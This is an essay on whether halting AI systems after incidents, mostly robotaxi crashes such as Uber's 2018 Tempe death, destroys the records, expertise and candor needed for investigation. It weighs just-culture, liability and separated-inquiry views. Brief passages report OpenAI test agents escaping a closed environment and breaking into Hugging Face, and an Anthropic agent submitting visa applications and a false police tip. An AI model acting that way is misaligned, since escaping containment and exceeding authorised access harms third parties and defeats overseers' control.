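# Do Shutdowns After AI Incidents Destroy the Knowledge Needed to Learn from Them?

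## Shutdowns after harm and the knowledge an incident leaves

When a self-driving car, a chatbot or another AI system hurts someone, a common first response is to shut it down, either by a regulator's order or by the company's choice. A shutdown protects people from further injury, but it may also lead to the loss of knowledge that investigators need to understand what happened. People disagree about how often this occurs and how much of the loss the shutdown itself causes.

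On the morning of December 6, 2025, a driverless taxi belonging to the operator Hello hit two pedestrians in Zhuzhou, a city in central China. Ngo (2025), in *China's first major robotaxi crash leaves two pedestrians in intensive care*, reported that one of them lay trapped beneath the car while bystanders tried to lift it. The local service then stopped temporarily, according to the business news site Bamboo Works. An investigator who opened the case today, a year later, would need to know what the car's sensors detected before the impact and which software version it was running. The investigator would also need someone to explain why that version behaved as it did, and that person may have changed jobs. Learning about any earlier warnings would depend on people at the company being truthful.

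Here, an *incident* is an event in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. A *near miss* is an incident that could have caused harm but did not. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, also count near misses as incidents. The OECD, an intergovernmental body whose definitions many AI researchers borrow, uses "incident" only for events that led to harm and calls an event that could plausibly lead to harm a "hazard".

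The wider sense suits this subject better, because regulators also stop systems after near misses. On November 5, 2026, three Waymo robotaxis drove into an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, California. In a separate incident, a Waymo car tried to get around Highway Patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. Waymo reported no injuries or collisions, but on November 11 the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the state's permits for driverless cars, barred the company from freeways (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

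### Records, expertise and candor

Investigators of a robotaxi crash work from records, including camera footage, sensor logs, the commands the software sent to the brakes and steering, and the exact software version. For an AI agent, a model that takes actions such as browsing or running code, the records include the prompts (the text that goes into the model) and the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) add change logs, random seeds and details of every tool the agent used, and note that reconstructing an incident can require the same model version in the same runtime environment. An investigator who has only a log can read what the system did but cannot rerun it with different inputs to see whether it does the same thing again.

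Switching a system off deletes none of this, but it can be lost later, mostly through neglect. Many logs are set to be deleted after a fixed period, even if lawyers are still negotiating. Anthropic's policy in 2025, as Ezell and colleagues describe it, was to keep a model's inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and longer for detected violations of its usage rules. Under agreements with some approved customers, it stored nothing unless the law required it. Unless someone extends the period in the first weeks, the logs may be gone before anyone asks for them. Meanwhile, engineers repair the fault and replace the version that failed. If the company then ends the program, someone has to keep paying for the storage and for the software that opens the files.

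A shutdown can also protect records, because a parked fleet stops changing if nobody touches its software. Waymo's vehicles and software change constantly, which is why Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT's AgeLab, told Sataua that the company's past mileage is hard to interpret.

Regulators can go further and demand records. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the state's current rules for commercial robotaxis, requires manufacturers to store sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision and preserve it for three years. The department can also demand the software version and an account of the contributing causes. But the preservation rule applies only after a collision, so it does not cover a near miss like the one near Burlingame. It also guarantees data only up to the impact, although the worst harm may come afterwards, as it did when a Cruise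 robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023. The department may ask for more data, but the company may not have kept it.

Even complete records need people who can interpret them. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), a guide from researchers at the British and American government AI testing bodies and several other institutions, treats raw logs as unstructured material that analysts must convert into structured data before they can use it to answer questions. A good analyst does this work partly with *tacit knowledge*, the skill and understanding that people have but have not written down.

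In April 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, and the new version flattered users excessively. The cause was not obvious even to OpenAI, whose explanation, quoted by Ezell and colleagues, was that several changes had each looked beneficial but may have caused the problem in combination. A change log would list those changes, but knowing which combination to suspect probably requires someone who worked on them.

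A long halt can gradually erode this expertise. Test drivers and operations staff have nothing to do, so the company reassigns or dismisses them. Engineers with other offers leave. Those who stay move to new projects and forget details. If the program closes, it breaks up a group whose members could correct one another's memories. A short halt may have the opposite effect, because it moves engineers from new features to working on the fault. But a halt doesn't guarantee a lasting fix. Waymo had already paused its freeway rides once in 2026, after similar incidents in May. It took corrective action and began restoring them in late July, but by November its cars were driving into construction zones again.

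*Candor* is the willingness to report fully and truthfully what went wrong, including facts that could bring punishment. It is harder to study than records or staffing because reports that were never written are difficult to count. An engineer notices a fault, decides whether to put it in writing and tells a manager, and the company then decides what to tell the regulator. Anyone in this chain who expects a truthful account to get the program stopped has a reason to be vague. Wei and Heim make the same argument about fines, saying that a voluntary channel that leads straight to a regulator will not work if the prospect of a fine deters the people who should use it. They found that few reporting systems are built both for learning and for holding companies to account, because the two goals often call for opposite designs.

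A shutdown may make staff less candid after the next incident, even if they speak openly in the investigation that follows the shutdown. It may have the same effect on staff at another company who watched what happened.

Some halts risk little loss of candor because the facts were coming out anyway. A driver filmed the Waymo car trying to pass the Highway Patrol, and the video spread on social media (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). A halt can also produce an explanation that nobody would otherwise have written. Under California's rules, a suspended company gets its permit back only after it describes, to the department's satisfaction, how it dealt with the deficiencies. This gives the company an incentive to explain the fault, but also to describe it as solved.

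### From a pause to a deletion order

A *halt* is any stop to a system's operation, whether ordered or voluntary, brief or lasting. The word covers measures with very different consequences.

| Halt | What happens | What it mainly puts at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | The company stops some or all operation and decides when to resume | Outside access, since no regulator sets conditions for the return |
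| Partial restriction | A regulator limits places, hours, speeds or fleet size | The failed software version, which updates may replace while the rest of the service runs |
| Suspension | A regulator stops operation until the company meets conditions | Staff, if it drags on; candor, if a truthful report brought it about |
| Revocation | A regulator withdraws the permit | Staff, and the company's reason to cooperate |
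| Closure | The program ends for good, and the company disbands, sells or absorbs the team | Expertise first, then records that nobody pays to keep |
| Deletion order | An authority makes the company destroy a model | The weights, and with them the chance to re-run the incident |

Several of these can happen at once. California's order in November 2026 was a partial restriction, and Waymo then voluntarily paused freeway rides in its other markets to "evaluate our performance", as it told Paoletto. It kept testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, and it still provides more than half a million rides a week on surface streets. Its engineers therefore still have jobs, a working fleet and fresh data on the fault that caused the trouble. Uber's halt in 2018 was wider, because it stopped its road tests after one of its cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona.

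Targeted limits are a fairly new tool in California. In *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the California DMV announced broader powers to restrict fleet size, location, speed and operation in bad weather. A suspension is less targeted, but it can still leave the team with work to do. When the department suspended Cruise's driverless permits in 2023, it set no end date but let the company test with a safety driver, according to its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023).

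Much of the difference between these measures depends on whether the company expects to return. A company that hopes to get its permit back has a reason to keep its engineers, store its logs and answer the regulator's questions. For a company without that hope, all three are only expenses. The legal label is an imperfect guide to what a company expects. In California a revocation isn't necessarily final, because the department can replace it with a suspension after a hearing. A suspension with no end in sight may also persuade an owner to give up.

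### Precaution, punishment and money

A precautionary halt keeps people safe while nobody knows whether the system is fit to run, and it should end once the danger has gone. It differs from a punitive halt, which responds to something the company did and would make sense even if engineers had fixed the fault overnight. Real orders mix the two. In its order to Cruise, California DMV (2023) cited both the vehicle's behavior and the company's failure to disclose part of it. The failure to disclose was also partly a safety matter, since the department argued that the omission hindered its evaluation of the cars.

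A precautionary halt loses a company as many fares as a punitive one of the same length, so it can discourage reporting just as much. The conduct that triggers a halt probably matters more to the company than whether the halt is meant as precaution or punishment. A company has a reason to stay silent if honest reports lead to halts, but it risks a halt by staying silent if concealment triggers them. California's rules include both triggers, since the department can suspend a permit immediately because the vehicles are an imminent hazard or because the manufacturer misrepresented safety information.

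Fines, lawsuits and prosecutions are separate from shutdowns and can happen without one. Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of harms from AI, thinks lawsuits explain much of why companies share so little. A company may have to give its written records of harm to the other side in court, and McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, argues that the companies best able to explain AI failures are therefore the most reluctant to document them. In March 2026 a jury ordered Meta and Google to pay damages in a trial over social media addiction, with roughly two thousand other lawsuits waiting on the result. McGregor bases his argument on incentives and eight years of running the database, and does not measure how much companies withhold. If the argument is even partly right, companies would have withheld some of the information missing after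 a shutdown even if there had been no shutdown.

Robotaxi and AI programs can lose money for years, and an owner may already be looking to exit when an incident happens. A suspension adds to the losses because the program loses its fares but still has to pay most of its wages. A closure that follows a suspension may therefore be due largely, partly or not at all to the regulator, and the order of events doesn't show which. It helps to know what the owner was saying about costs before the incident, and whether the regulator had already offered a way to resume operations when the owner quit.

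### Who learns

A shutdown can help one group learn from an incident while keeping another from learning. The company learns by working on its own system. Its rivals learn if they find out the cause in time to check for the same fault. Regulators and the public learn if someone outside the company obtains the evidence and publishes what it means.

China's response to a robotaxi failure in 2026 affected these groups differently. Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026) reports that in March around 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go cars stopped suddenly in the streets of Wuhan, stranding some passengers in fast-moving traffic. Baidu's service in the city stopped while local authorities investigated. The government also froze new licenses for the whole industry, which kept rivals from adding cars or entering new cities, according to people familiar with the matter who spoke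 to Bloomberg, as relayed in The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports*. Those rivals lost the experience that larger fleets would have given them. On April 14 three ministries called for self-inspections nationwide, as Bamboo Works reported. A company that inspects its own cars may well find something, but it will search better if it knows what failed at Baidu.

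That kind of information is seldom shared. McGregor started the database because companies were repeating one another's mistakes, but eight years later it has not encouraged sharing as hoped. Public databases draw largely on news reports and voluntary submissions, and Ezell and colleagues note that these databases lack activity logs and system details. They give the example of two accidents involving the same autonomous vehicle and similar injuries. The vehicle braked unexpectedly in one and misidentified a stop sign in the other, but a coarse catalog could list both under the same heading.

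Outsiders can sometimes get evidence without a shutdown. After a Waymo car struck a child near a school in January 2026, two federal agencies opened investigations: the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which can order recalls, and the National Transportation Safety Board, which studies the causes of accidents. Both investigations were still open months later, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*, and Waymo was still carrying passengers.

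## Three views of what shutdowns do to learning

Safety researchers, lawyers and critics of the AI companies disagree about what a halt does to knowledge. One camp thinks punishment causes knowledge to be lost, and another thinks companies share it only under threat. A third would stop the system at once but have one body investigate causes and another handle penalties. Most of the older work concerns pilots, nurses and doctors who faced discipline, prosecution or lawsuits. Several of the arguments are weakest where they extend this work to an AI company under a halt.

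### Punitive shutdowns destroy knowledge

In *Engineering a Safety Culture*, the psychologist James Reason (1997) writes that people in direct contact with a hazard, such as pilots and maintenance engineers, know about errors and near misses that nobody else saw, but few of them want to confess. Reports take extra work, and managers may ignore them. Reason considers the strongest deterrent to be a lack of trust, and with it the fear of reprisals. His remedy is a *just culture*, in which an organization does not punish honest errors but does punish recklessness and concealment.

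Sidney Dekker, a safety scientist, extended the argument to criminal law in *The criminalization of human error in aviation and healthcare* (2010). He writes that professionals who fear prosecution often get better at making the evidence of a mistake disappear. One of his examples is the June 1995 crash of an Ansett airliner near Palmerston North, New Zealand, which killed four people. Investigators gave the cockpit voice recorder to prosecutors, and the pilots faced possible manslaughter charges. Other pilots sued to keep such recordings from the police, lost, and soon began disabling the recorders on their flights.

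Companies may have a similar reason to keep quiet. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI published a summary, although state law arguably didn't require one. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues that as long as reporting stays almost entirely voluntary, companies that offer information will face more scrutiny than those that cooperate less.

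Extended to halts, these works support the following argument:

1. People who were involved in an incident know things about it that no record contains.
2. They will withhold those things if a truthful account could bring punishment.
3. A punitive halt is a punishment of this kind for the company and its staff, and people at other companies see it happen.
4. A punitive halt also disperses the people who understood the system.

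Therefore, punitive halts destroy knowledge that could have prevented later harm.

AI systems keep detailed logs, so what people remember may matter less than it did in Reason's examples. In the 1990s British Airways already scanned the data recorder from each flight for events outside safe norms, and it kept the crews anonymous. But the airline felt that its technical reports missed the human side of an incident, so from 1992 it invited pilots to fill in a confidential questionnaire, which brought 550 usable responses in the first year. Recorders also work only while the people they record leave them on, as the New Zealand case shows. An engineer who decides how much an AI agent logs, and for how long, could do what the New Zealand pilots did by changing a setting.

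Safety professionals widely accept that fear keeps people quiet. EUROCONTROL's *Just Culture Manifesto*, a statement from European aviation, lists cooperation, trust and reporting among the things that unfair blame reduces. Reason quotes two people who helped run reporting programs at NASA and British Airways and who thought that disciplining a single reporter could stop the flow of useful reports. In medicine, however, Hyman and Silver's *The Poor State of Health Care Quality in the U.S.* challenges the conventional wisdom that malpractice suits make doctors hide mistakes. Reason's list of deterrents to reporting helps their case, since a busy worker who expects managers to ignore a report may not write it even without fear.

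The argument is weakest when it is applied to companies instead of workers. A robotaxi company's managers choose how much risk to take with other people's lives, and the company stands to profit from that risk. Dekker's review excludes workplaces such as construction sites and food-processing plants, where many people believe managers' decisions call for criminal law. It also excludes road traffic, where the public broadly supports punishing negligence and recklessness. A robotaxi company is more like these cases than like the pilots and nurses he discusses.

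Companies also fear exposure, though for different reasons. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors limited government, warned that incident reports could lead to lawsuits. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a nonprofit that wants a national database of AI incidents, took the opposite view in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025). She argued that a company that took part in such a system, learned from it and made improvements would have written proof of its diligence.

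Which of them is right depends on what the court has to decide. Jeanmarie's defense works where a company can win by showing that it acted reasonably. Under strict liability, where a company must pay for harm it causes however careful it was, the same documents would help prove the harm and do much less for the defense. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state's November 2026 lawsuit draws on OpenAI's own published findings, so Thierer's worry is no longer hypothetical. Arnold and Llerena want mandatory reporting, with confidentiality and investigative powers, rather than leniency toward companies. If every company has to report, an honest company no longer stands out for disclosing its incidents.

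The claim about dispersal has less support. Dekker told the physician Robert Wachter, in PSNet's *In Conversation With… Sidney Dekker, MA, MSc, PhD* (2013), that a hospital that tries to eliminate error through punishment loses good practitioners as well as information. He described a Seattle nurse whose hospital dismissed her after she gave a child an overdose. Nobody else would hire her. AI engineers may find new jobs easily and take their general skills with them, but what they know about one company's braking software is of little use to the next employer, and a confidentiality agreement may forbid sharing it.

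Organizations must also decide who deserves punishment. Reason rejects a blanket amnesty, which he thinks workers would find neither credible nor just. He recommends separating honest errors from culpable ones with Neil Johnston's "substitution test", in which investigators consider whether someone else with the same training and experience, in the same position and seeing events as they looked at the time, would probably have done the same thing. If so, blaming the individual only hides the faults of the system.

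The test gives odd results when applied to a company, because it excuses workers on the grounds that their organization trained and equipped them, and here the organization itself is being judged. If every leading AI company runs the same dangerous tests, each company would be excused. OpenAI's spokesperson made roughly this argument when complaining that California had singled the company out over a challenge that every major lab had identified. A regulator who accepted the argument could not hold anyone responsible for practices shared across the industry.

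Dekker objects instead that the line between honest and culpable conduct depends on who draws it. A Swedish court convicted a nurse of a medication error in a year when others had reported more than 300 errors of the same kind to the regulator. He also cites research by Terry von Thaden on American hospitals, where doctors typically found the outcomes of just-culture procedures fair and nurses typically did not. He would include people who do the daily work in the judgment, and would punish only after ruling out every reasonable explanation in the system. This didn't satisfy Wachter, who asked about surgeons who don't believe in the safety checklist and worried that people could ignore any rule until the system was perfect. His worry is more serious for a company than for a surgeon, because the company would be citing flaws in a system it built.

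A just culture allows punishment for concealment, so it does not protect a company that a regulator halts for hiding evidence. The argument applies only to halts that punish honest mistakes or honest reports. Even in those cases, the lost reports may not have prevented much. Reason cites a Swedish study in which workers made more suggestions under an incident-reporting scheme, but accidents did not fall significantly. After workers were trained to recognize critical incidents, the severity of injuries fell by 56 percent, but accidents were just as frequent. These accidents mostly involved individual workers, whereas a fleet of robotaxis runs on shared software, so one good report could lead to a repair in every car.

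### Shutdowns and liability force information out

A halt protects people on the street even if nobody learns from it, and supporters of a just culture don't deny this. Supporters of the deterrence argument think that costly failures also produce knowledge.

Keith Porcaro (2026), who teaches law at Duke University, argues in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* that advanced AI models fit an old category of American law. Courts treat a few activities, such as blasting with dynamite or handling nuclear waste, as "ultrahazardous" because they remain seriously risky even when everyone is careful. Porcaro thinks advanced models qualify because their makers admit that guardrails are imperfect. In most injury cases, the injured person has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care, but anyone who carries out an ultrahazardous activity is strictly liable, meaning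 liable even if they were careful. A court might then hold the company that hosts a model and the customer who uses it each liable for all of the harm. It would not have to work out from cutting-edge research what reasonable care looks like. Porcaro expects stiff financial penalties to produce better safeguards than voluntary meetings do.

Other critics focus on what companies choose to disclose. Alex Turner, Amber Scorah and Koch (2026) draw on experience inside a leading AI lab and of helping whistleblowers. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, they argue that a company under voluntary rules "shares only what it wants and hides the rest". Their main example is OpenAI, which disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in only after Hugging Face had announced the breach.

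The full argument runs:

1. The company that runs an AI system holds most of the facts about its failures.
2. Companies seldom volunteer facts that damage them.
3. A company that pays heavily for failures has a reason to find their causes and fix them.
4. Courts and regulators with the power to punish can also make a company hand over evidence.

Therefore, halts and liability protect the public and bring out more information than leniency would.

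Companies do not always know what their agents have done, and a subpoena cannot extract facts that a company hasn't noticed. Porcaro relays a Reuters report that OpenAI took nearly a week to realize that its agents were behind the break-in, and Hugging Face had by then contacted the FBI. In October 2026 Anthropic revealed that one of its agents had tried to fill in American visa applications and had sent a false tip about a murder to the Philadelphia police. It told the governments months after the events, apparently because it had only just found them in old logs (Kahn 2026, *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*). Supporters of deterrence can answer that serious consequences for failure would make companies check their logs sooner.

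These delays also complicate the charge of concealment, since a company that discloses late may not have known about the incident for part of that time. Koch and his co-authors describe a better example, another OpenAI incident that they say the company kept quiet for weeks until outside investigators found it. Older industries supply clearer evidence. Wei and Heim describe car manufacturers that answered safety regulators with denials and confusing language, including one that later recalled its vehicles for the faults it had denied. They also cite a study of American laws that require companies to report data breaches. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report thefts even when the thief had also taken the key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 percent.

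Porcaro's claim about incentives has support in Congress. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties have pushed for civil and criminal liability. But a company is penalized for a failure only if someone finds out about it, so it can respond to the threat of liability by preventing harm or by hiding it. Besides keeping fewer records, it can settle claims confidentially, as Wei and Heim note manufacturers have done to keep defects from the public.

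Suppose that reporting an incident costs a company $10 million for certain, and that concealing it costs $30 million if someone discovers it. A company that cares only about its average loss will conceal the incident if it thinks the chance of discovery is below one in three. Doubling both penalties doesn't change that threshold. The threshold drops to one in ten if the authorities cut the penalty for reporting to $3 million, or if they leave it at $10 million and raise the penalty for concealment to $100 million. The size of the penalties therefore matters less for honest reporting than their ratio and the chance of discovery. Supporters of tougher deterrence and supporters of a just culture could both accept this.

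Liability also fails to address most near misses, because without harm there is usually nobody to compensate. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82 percent of reported safety incidents harmed no one and fewer than 1 percent caused major harm. Porcaro concedes that courts have traditionally applied the ultrahazardous category to physical injury and property damage, so data theft might fall outside it. A regulator can act on a near miss, as California did with Waymo's freeway driving. This is one reason the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) has a point in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, where he supports liability but does not treat it as a substitute for regulation.

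The best evidence that punishment brings out facts comes from hospitals. In *A Dose of Reality for Medical Malpractice Reform*, the legal scholar Joanna Schwartz (2013) studied how hospitals use malpractice suits in their safety work. Lawsuits can reveal errors that staff never reported, and legal demands for documents and testimony can turn up useful details, as Schwartz wrote in a newspaper article the same year. She admits that patients file too few claims to give an accurate picture. According to her summary for UCLA, hospitals know this and allow for it, and they have become more open without any new limits on lawsuits.

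A hospital that loses a lawsuit keeps treating patients, with most of the same staff and the case file to study, whereas an AI program that closes has no operation left to improve. Schwartz's work therefore supports liability for companies that keep operating but gives little support to closure. The power to compel evidence also has limits, since California alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little beyond public material (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). A suspension may work better than a subpoena because the company loses money every day until it satisfies the regulator.

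### Stop the system, keep the evidence, separate the inquiry

A third camp thinks each of the other two is right about a different task. They agree that fear spoils an inquiry that depends on people speaking freely, and that leniency lets companies escape punishment. They would give the two tasks to different bodies. One would run a *no-blame investigation*, which seeks causes and has no power to assign fault or penalties. The other would decide on punishment.

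Reason had already listed this separation among five conditions for good reporting, along with protection from discipline as far as practicable, confidentiality, quick and useful feedback, and an easy form. Wei and Heim reviewed nine American industries and concluded that a government that wants both learning and accountability may need several reporting systems, each with one goal. For example, companies could share information voluntarily through one system, while citizens could report harms through another that could trigger an audit.

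Their finding supports an argument with four premises:

1. A regulator can halt a dangerous system without deciding who is to blame.
2. Learning requires frank accounts and punishment requires proof against a named party, so a single system designed for both will do at least one of them badly.
3. Separate bodies can do the two jobs at the same time.
4. *Evidence preservation*, which means keeping the system, its records and its surroundings in a state that lets others reconstruct an incident, can serve both bodies.

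Therefore, regulators should stop the system, secure the evidence, and keep the inquiry into causes apart from the decision on penalties.

Even a halt that blames nobody can discourage reporting, since the company still loses its fares. A halt that covers only the faulty function and ends as soon as engineers have fixed it might help. A *safe harbor*, a legal promise that a qualifying report or act will not bring specified penalties, could also protect the company from fines, but it could not sensibly promise to keep dangerous cars on the road. Companies will therefore still have some reason not to report as long as regulators can act on what they learn.

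Learning and punishment may also conflict less than Wei and Heim suggest. They found that systems with both goals are rare, which doesn't show that such systems fail. British Airways, which could dismiss its flight crews, required them to report safety events under their own names. It promised not to discipline them except in the rare cases where an employee did something no reasonably prudent colleague would have done. In Reason's judgment, this combination of the two goals worked. But the airline still saw a need for a separate channel, so it added the confidential questionnaire, which only its safety department could see, and destroyed each one after processing it.

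Government regulators have a further conflict of interest. Wei and Heim point out that a regulator may avoid inviting reports that would reflect badly on its own work. An investigator that has no rules to defend has less reason to avoid such reports. In the United States, pilots can send confidential reports to NASA, which has no power over their licenses, and the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes but cannot regulate.

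It is uncertain whether AI companies would cooperate with such bodies. American railroads got a program modeled on aviation's, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined. Wei and Heim expect similar difficulty in AI, because competitors guard technical details and the industry has almost no labor unions, which help run some of the aviation programs. Arnold and Llerena would avoid the problem by making reports compulsory and letting companies anonymize and combine them, but a reporting requirement can't make engineers speculate honestly about what went wrong.

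Anonymity would also be hard to achieve. NASA removes the airline, flight number and date from a report, and so many airlines fly that few readers could guess the source. Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, so a description of an unusual failure might identify the company at once. Anonymous reports make a halt difficult too, because a regulator has to know whose system to stop. NASA's program avoids this problem by issuing alerts about a hazard, such as a confusing procedure or a faulty navigation aid, without naming whoever reported it. It had issued about 1,700 alerts and notices by the mid-1990s. This approach works for hazards in shared equipment, but an alert about a hazard in one company's model identifies the company.

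The New Zealand case shows how separation can fail. As far as Dekker's account shows, the investigators did not want to punish anyone, but prosecutors still obtained the recording from them. Separation depends on the law that keeps investigators' material out of court. Few people want that protection to be absolute. The Flight Safety Foundation, which argues that accurate information is worth more than the "retributive satisfaction" of a conviction, accepts that some crashes will lead to legal proceedings. *Retributive and Restorative Just Cultures*, a chapter of Dekker's book on the subject, explains that a 2003 European directive told states not to take legal action against people who reported aviation incidents, except for gross negligence. A pilot deciding whether to report has to guess how someone else will later apply that exception.

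Preserved evidence is also less useful for learning than supporters might hope, because the engineers who could explain it may leave during a long inquiry. Supporters could reply that investigators should interview these engineers in the first weeks, but investigators may not yet know to ask about the cause.

### Four points of disagreement

All three camps would stop a system that is about to hurt someone. They disagree on four questions of fact and law, and evidence could narrow each disagreement.

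The just-culture camp's fear of closures is justified only if expertise is hard to replace. If a new team can understand an old system from documents and a few former employees, a closure does much less harm than the camp supposes. Programs that stopped and later restarted would provide good evidence. Researchers could compare restarts that rehired the original staff with restarts that relied on the files, looking at how long each took to reach its earlier performance and which old mistakes it repeated. They would have to allow for technical change, because a new team may struggle with an old design or may not need it. They could also follow engineers to their next jobs to find out what knowledge they still use.

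Counts of reports alone cannot show whether fear reduces reporting, because a rise after a promise of leniency may mean that workers became more candid or that more incidents occurred. Researchers also need an independent count of incidents to work out what share people reported. One study that Wei and Heim cite, for example, estimated that 91 percent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the American aviation regulator's reporting systems. An AI company could compare the faults in its agents' logs with the faults its engineers reported, before and after a competitor's suspension. Researchers could also use changes in the law as a test, if they compare places that changed their rules with similar places that did not. The hardest question is whether findings about nurses apply to companies, whose lawyers may react to a threat quite differently.

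Supporters of deterrence and of leniency also disagree about whether penalties bring out facts that would otherwise stay hidden. A researcher could test this in a particular case by listing the facts that became public after a suspension or lawsuit and tracing how each one came out. A fact counts in favor of penalties if it emerged only under a subpoena or as a condition for getting a permit back, but it counts for much less if a journalist, a victim or a no-blame investigation would have found it anyway. This method understates the effect of penalties when a company publishes something voluntarily because it expects a court to demand it later. It also overstates their effect, because it can't include facts that employees never wrote down for fear of a lawsuit.

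The last disagreement is about whether a law can protect disclosure without excusing wrongdoing, as the separation camp's position requires. The most useful cases to study are those in which someone reported an incident and a prosecutor or regulator then suspected recklessness. If authorities often built their case from other evidence, such as logs or outside witnesses, then protecting the report did little to hinder them. If culpable companies often escaped because they had reported first, critics of safe harbors are right to object. Researchers should also ask potential reporters whether they know the rules and trust them, since the protection won't encourage reporting if they don't. Even people who agreed on all these facts could disagree about how many guilty companies a legislature should leave unpunished in return for better information, particularly if one of them had been injured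 in an incident.

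## What survived Uber's halt after the 2018 death in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, when it hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed, but she was looking at her phone. Uber stopped testing, started again nine months later and sold the program two years after that. Because the sale came so long after the halt, this case gives an unusually good chance to separate their effects.

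### Nine months off the road

Uber's self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group (ATG), had more than 1,000 employees at five locations. It grounded its test cars everywhere right after the crash, before any regulator told it to. Arizona's governor suspended its testing in the state on March 26, after Uber had already stopped. In May Uber ended its Arizona operation for good. In July it dismissed about 100 safety drivers in Pittsburgh, where ATG had its headquarters, and created 55 jobs with more technical duties that they could apply for.

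Meanwhile ATG reviewed its own practices and paid an outside firm to examine its safety culture. It also hired Christopher Hart, a former chair of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), as an adviser while the NTSB was investigating the crash, as Dale (2018) reported for the Arizona radio station KJZZ. Tests resumed on December 20 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. The cars drove at no more than 25 miles per hour with two employees in each, whereas in Tempe they had driven at up to 45 with one. Eleven months later, ATG was still testing only on that loop.

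Uber's self-driving unit, ATG, still had value to investors after the halt. In April 2019 Toyota, the car-parts maker Denso and a SoftBank fund agreed to invest $1 billion in it. Uber sold ATG to Aurora, another developer of self-driving vehicles, in December 2020 and invested $400 million in Aurora as part of the deal. By then the pandemic had badly hurt Uber's ride business, and ATG was still spending heavily with little income expected soon. The crash probably delayed ATG's work and damaged its reputation, but it is hard to blame the sale on the halt because the sale came more than two years after the crash.

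### How investigators reconstructed the crash

The NTSB made Uber a party to its no-blame investigation, along with Volvo, which built the car, and Arizona's transportation department, so Noah Zych, ATG's chief of staff, sat in the group that examined the software. Uber handed over data covering the car's preparation and its 39 minutes on public roads. When investigators asked, it gave them a playback of what the sensors had picked up.

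The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives a timeline of the last seconds before the collision, based on this material. The car was traveling at about 44 miles per hour when its radar first detected Herzberg. The software then relied mainly on lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

| Seconds before impact | Software's classification | Predicted path |
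|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Standing still, or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

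The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was moving steadily across the road. ATG had also not programmed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but ATG had built in a one-second delay before hard braking because it worried about false alarms. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether. By then braking couldn't prevent it, so the system sounded an alert and started to slow the car gently. The safety driver turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

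Volvo's emergency braking might have saved Herzberg. Uber's ATG switched it off during automated driving, partly because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided hitting her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

Investigators could independently check only some of what Uber gave them. Volvo's recorders held a second copy of the data on the car's motion, and the two sets agreed. But the classifications came from Uber's system alone, and the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes part of that material as a summary that ATG provided. The investigators therefore depended on the company under investigation for the most important facts. There is no sign that Uber misled them, and the facts it supplied were damaging to it. NTSB members praised its cooperation,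 according to Transport Topics' *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture*.

Some useful records had never existed, so better preservation after the crash would not have helped. ATG filmed its safety drivers, but it couldn't show how often managers looked at the footage because it kept a note only when they found a violation. Its policy called for a drug test after a crash, but nobody at ATG asked the driver to take one.

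In November 2019 the NTSB released more than 400 pages of documents, as the Associated Press (2019) reported. Outsiders could now read how the software had failed, but only ATG could run it. ATG simulated the crash with a version of its software from September 2018. In the simulation, the software recognized Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. This is weak evidence that the new software was safe in general, since ATG's engineers knew exactly which crash it had to avoid. It is better evidence that, six months into the halt, ATG still had the data, the tools and enough of the right people to reconstruct the event and test a repair.

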